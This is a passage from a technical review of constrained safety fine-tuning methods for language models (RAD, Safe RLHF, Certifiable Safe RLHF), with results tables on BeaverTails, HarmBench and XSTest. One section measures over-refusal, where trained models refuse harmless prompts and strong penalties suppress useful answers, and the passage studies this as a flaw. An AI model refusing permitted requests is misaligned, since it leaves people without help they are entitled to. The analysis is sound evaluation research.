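The weights w(q) average 1 and can emphasise the worst outcomes. RAD estimates the quantiles from sampled responses, smooths the expression so it has usable gradients, and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the constraint.

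This expression counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a high value alone does not establish dominance. Suppose the reference policy's costs are −2 in 90% of cases and +18 in the other 10%, with a mean of 0. A new model has costs of −14 and +38 in the same proportions. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the paper's setting of κ = 10, although costs in the worst tenth have risen by 20. The new mean is −8.8, so the model would violate a mean limit of −10.

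With equal weights, RAD's constraint is never stricter than the corresponding limit on the mean. The reduction in mean cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so it can't exceed the improvements alone. Any advantage must come from weighting the quantiles or from the way the method trains. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth, a measure known as CVaR, would reject the model in the example.

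Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, using three seeds for each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF at a mean limit of −10. They used the cost model to classify responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' harmlessness on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial prompts. The reward column compares scores with Safe RLHF's.

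| Weighting | Emphasis | Safe responses | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All quantiles equally | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | Similar |
| VaR | Near one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% | Lower |
| CVaR | Only the worst outcomes | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | Lower |
| Linear | Rises steadily | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% | Lower |
| Power | Rises toward the worst outcomes | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | Similar |
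| Exponential | Rises toward the worst outcomes | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | Similar |
| Wang | Rises toward the worst outcomes | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% | Similar |

Safe RLHF raised the share of safe responses from 55% before training to 93%. Uniform weighting gave no clear improvement, which fits the argument above. Power and exponential weighting did best overall, producing more safe responses at a similar reward. But the differences are only about 3 percentage points, and VaR's results varied by 10 points between seeds.

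The CVaR model had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF, but more of its responses were safe, so a lower mean cost doesn't always indicate a safer model. The CVaR model also had a lower reward, so focusing on the worst outcomes did not prevent a loss of helpfulness.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The main results for RePO, HC-RLHF and RAD do not include refusal rates on harmless prompts. Reward scores and preference judgments measure over-refusal only indirectly, and HarmBench cannot measure it because refusing is the right response to its prompts.

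Pandit and colleagues provide one direct measurement for a model trained with a Lagrange multiplier. They used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Human judges decided whether each model had responded correctly:

| Model | Harmless prompts answered correctly | Harmful prompts refused correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 221 of 250 (88.4%) | 179 of 200 (89.5%) |
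| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 225 of 250 (90.0%) | 191 of 200 (95.5%) |

If all of Safe RLHF's 29 other responses to harmless prompts were refusals, its over-refusal rate was 11.6%. That is a noticeable flaw, but the model would still be far from refusing everything sensitive. The comparison does not include Alpaca-7B before safety training, so it does not show whether the multiplier caused these failures. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 18 of the 250 responses as safe. If it had been as strict during training, the trained model would probably have refused many more prompts, which is another reason to suspect a difference in the cut-off.

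Pandit and colleagues also tested a much stronger penalty, with λ fixed at 30. All the plotted responses to ordinary and jailbreak prompts were in the safe region, but many had low reward scores. They conclude that the penalty suppressed safe and useful answers. In theory, their penalty has no effect within the limit. But with λ this high, a single batch slightly above the limit may move the policy far into the safe region, where only the reward moves it back toward the limit.

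A final experiment varied the cost model and the training objective separately. Human judges assessed each model's responses to prompts from the researchers' own test set. The last column is the difference between the two before it:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% | 4.8% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 7.3% |
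| New | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% | 9.7% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 3.3% |

Changing only the cost model made more responses safe but doubled the share that were safe but unhelpful. This is surprising because the new cost model was designed to produce fewer false alarms. The two costs also have different scales (the new one runs from 0 to 1), so the same multiplier settings could have had a different effect. Changing both components gave the best result by a wide margin, but the prompts came from the same collection as the new cost model's training data. A cleaner test would count refusals on XSTest for the starting model and several checkpoints from one run, and record λ and the mean cost at each.
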